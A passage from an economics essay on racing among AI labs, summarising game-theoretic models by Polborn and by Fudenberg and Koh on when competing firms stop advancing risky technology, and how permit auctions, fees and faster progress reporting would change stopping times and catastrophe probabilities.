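Which firms remain also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project sometimes improves outcomes, even though it adds a competitor. But a permit auction could keep such a project out. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, a lab that devotes a fifth of its budget to safety pays 1.25 for each unit of research, while a careless rival pays 1. The safer lab would bid at most 19.8 for a permit to compete against one careless lab, while a second careless lab would bid up to 25. The auction would therefore favour careless labs unless the government required every bidder to meet the same safety standard.

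Economists disagree about whether more competitors increase the danger. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness. In that model, the most reckless competitor determines how far all of them can go. If the model is right, reducing the number of labs from five to two would not help unless it removed the most reckless one.

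### Why two labs may keep racing

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model in which each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, but it keeps earning profits from what it has built. The danger comes only from the more advanced firm's progress and usually grows as the technology advances.

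At first, the danger is small compared with the profit from further progress, and each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Later, each would prefer to stop, but only if the other stops too. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond a certain point, because each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will too.

This limit can still come very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit grows with its own technology, and the firms share the market according to how advanced they are. With one set of numbers, two firms stop after 3.5 units of time, when the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 78 percent. A single firm would stop after 1.0, when the chance is 22 percent.

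Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for an upper limit also works with more than two firms. Extending their example gives a limit of 3.9 for three firms and 4.3 for five, with catastrophe probabilities of 85 and 89 percent if the firms reach it. So in this example, reducing the number of firms from five to two would achieve much less than reducing it from two to one. A monopoly would have other dangers, such as concentrating power in one company.

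A fee paid at the start would not change when the remaining firms stopped. An annual charge that ended when a firm stopped would encourage it to stop earlier, but the effect would be small. With the same numbers, a charge equal to a firm's entire current profit would lower the limit from 3.5 to 3.1 and the probability of catastrophe from 78 to 71 percent. These figures are also inferences, since Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such charge.

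Two firms may race forever if they cannot see quickly enough that a rival has stopped. In another example, the danger is constant and leaves the firms only a 37 percent chance of surviving a year of racing. They may still race forever if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Getting the news sooner than that should be easy, but this threshold holds only if each firm is sure its rival would respond sensibly.

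Two firms find it much harder to stop when each doubts that the other is willing to. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. If news about the other firm takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, they might still manage to stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news arrives in less than about seven months. A licence that required labs to report their progress could therefore help two labs stop in this example, but only if the reports arrived that quickly.
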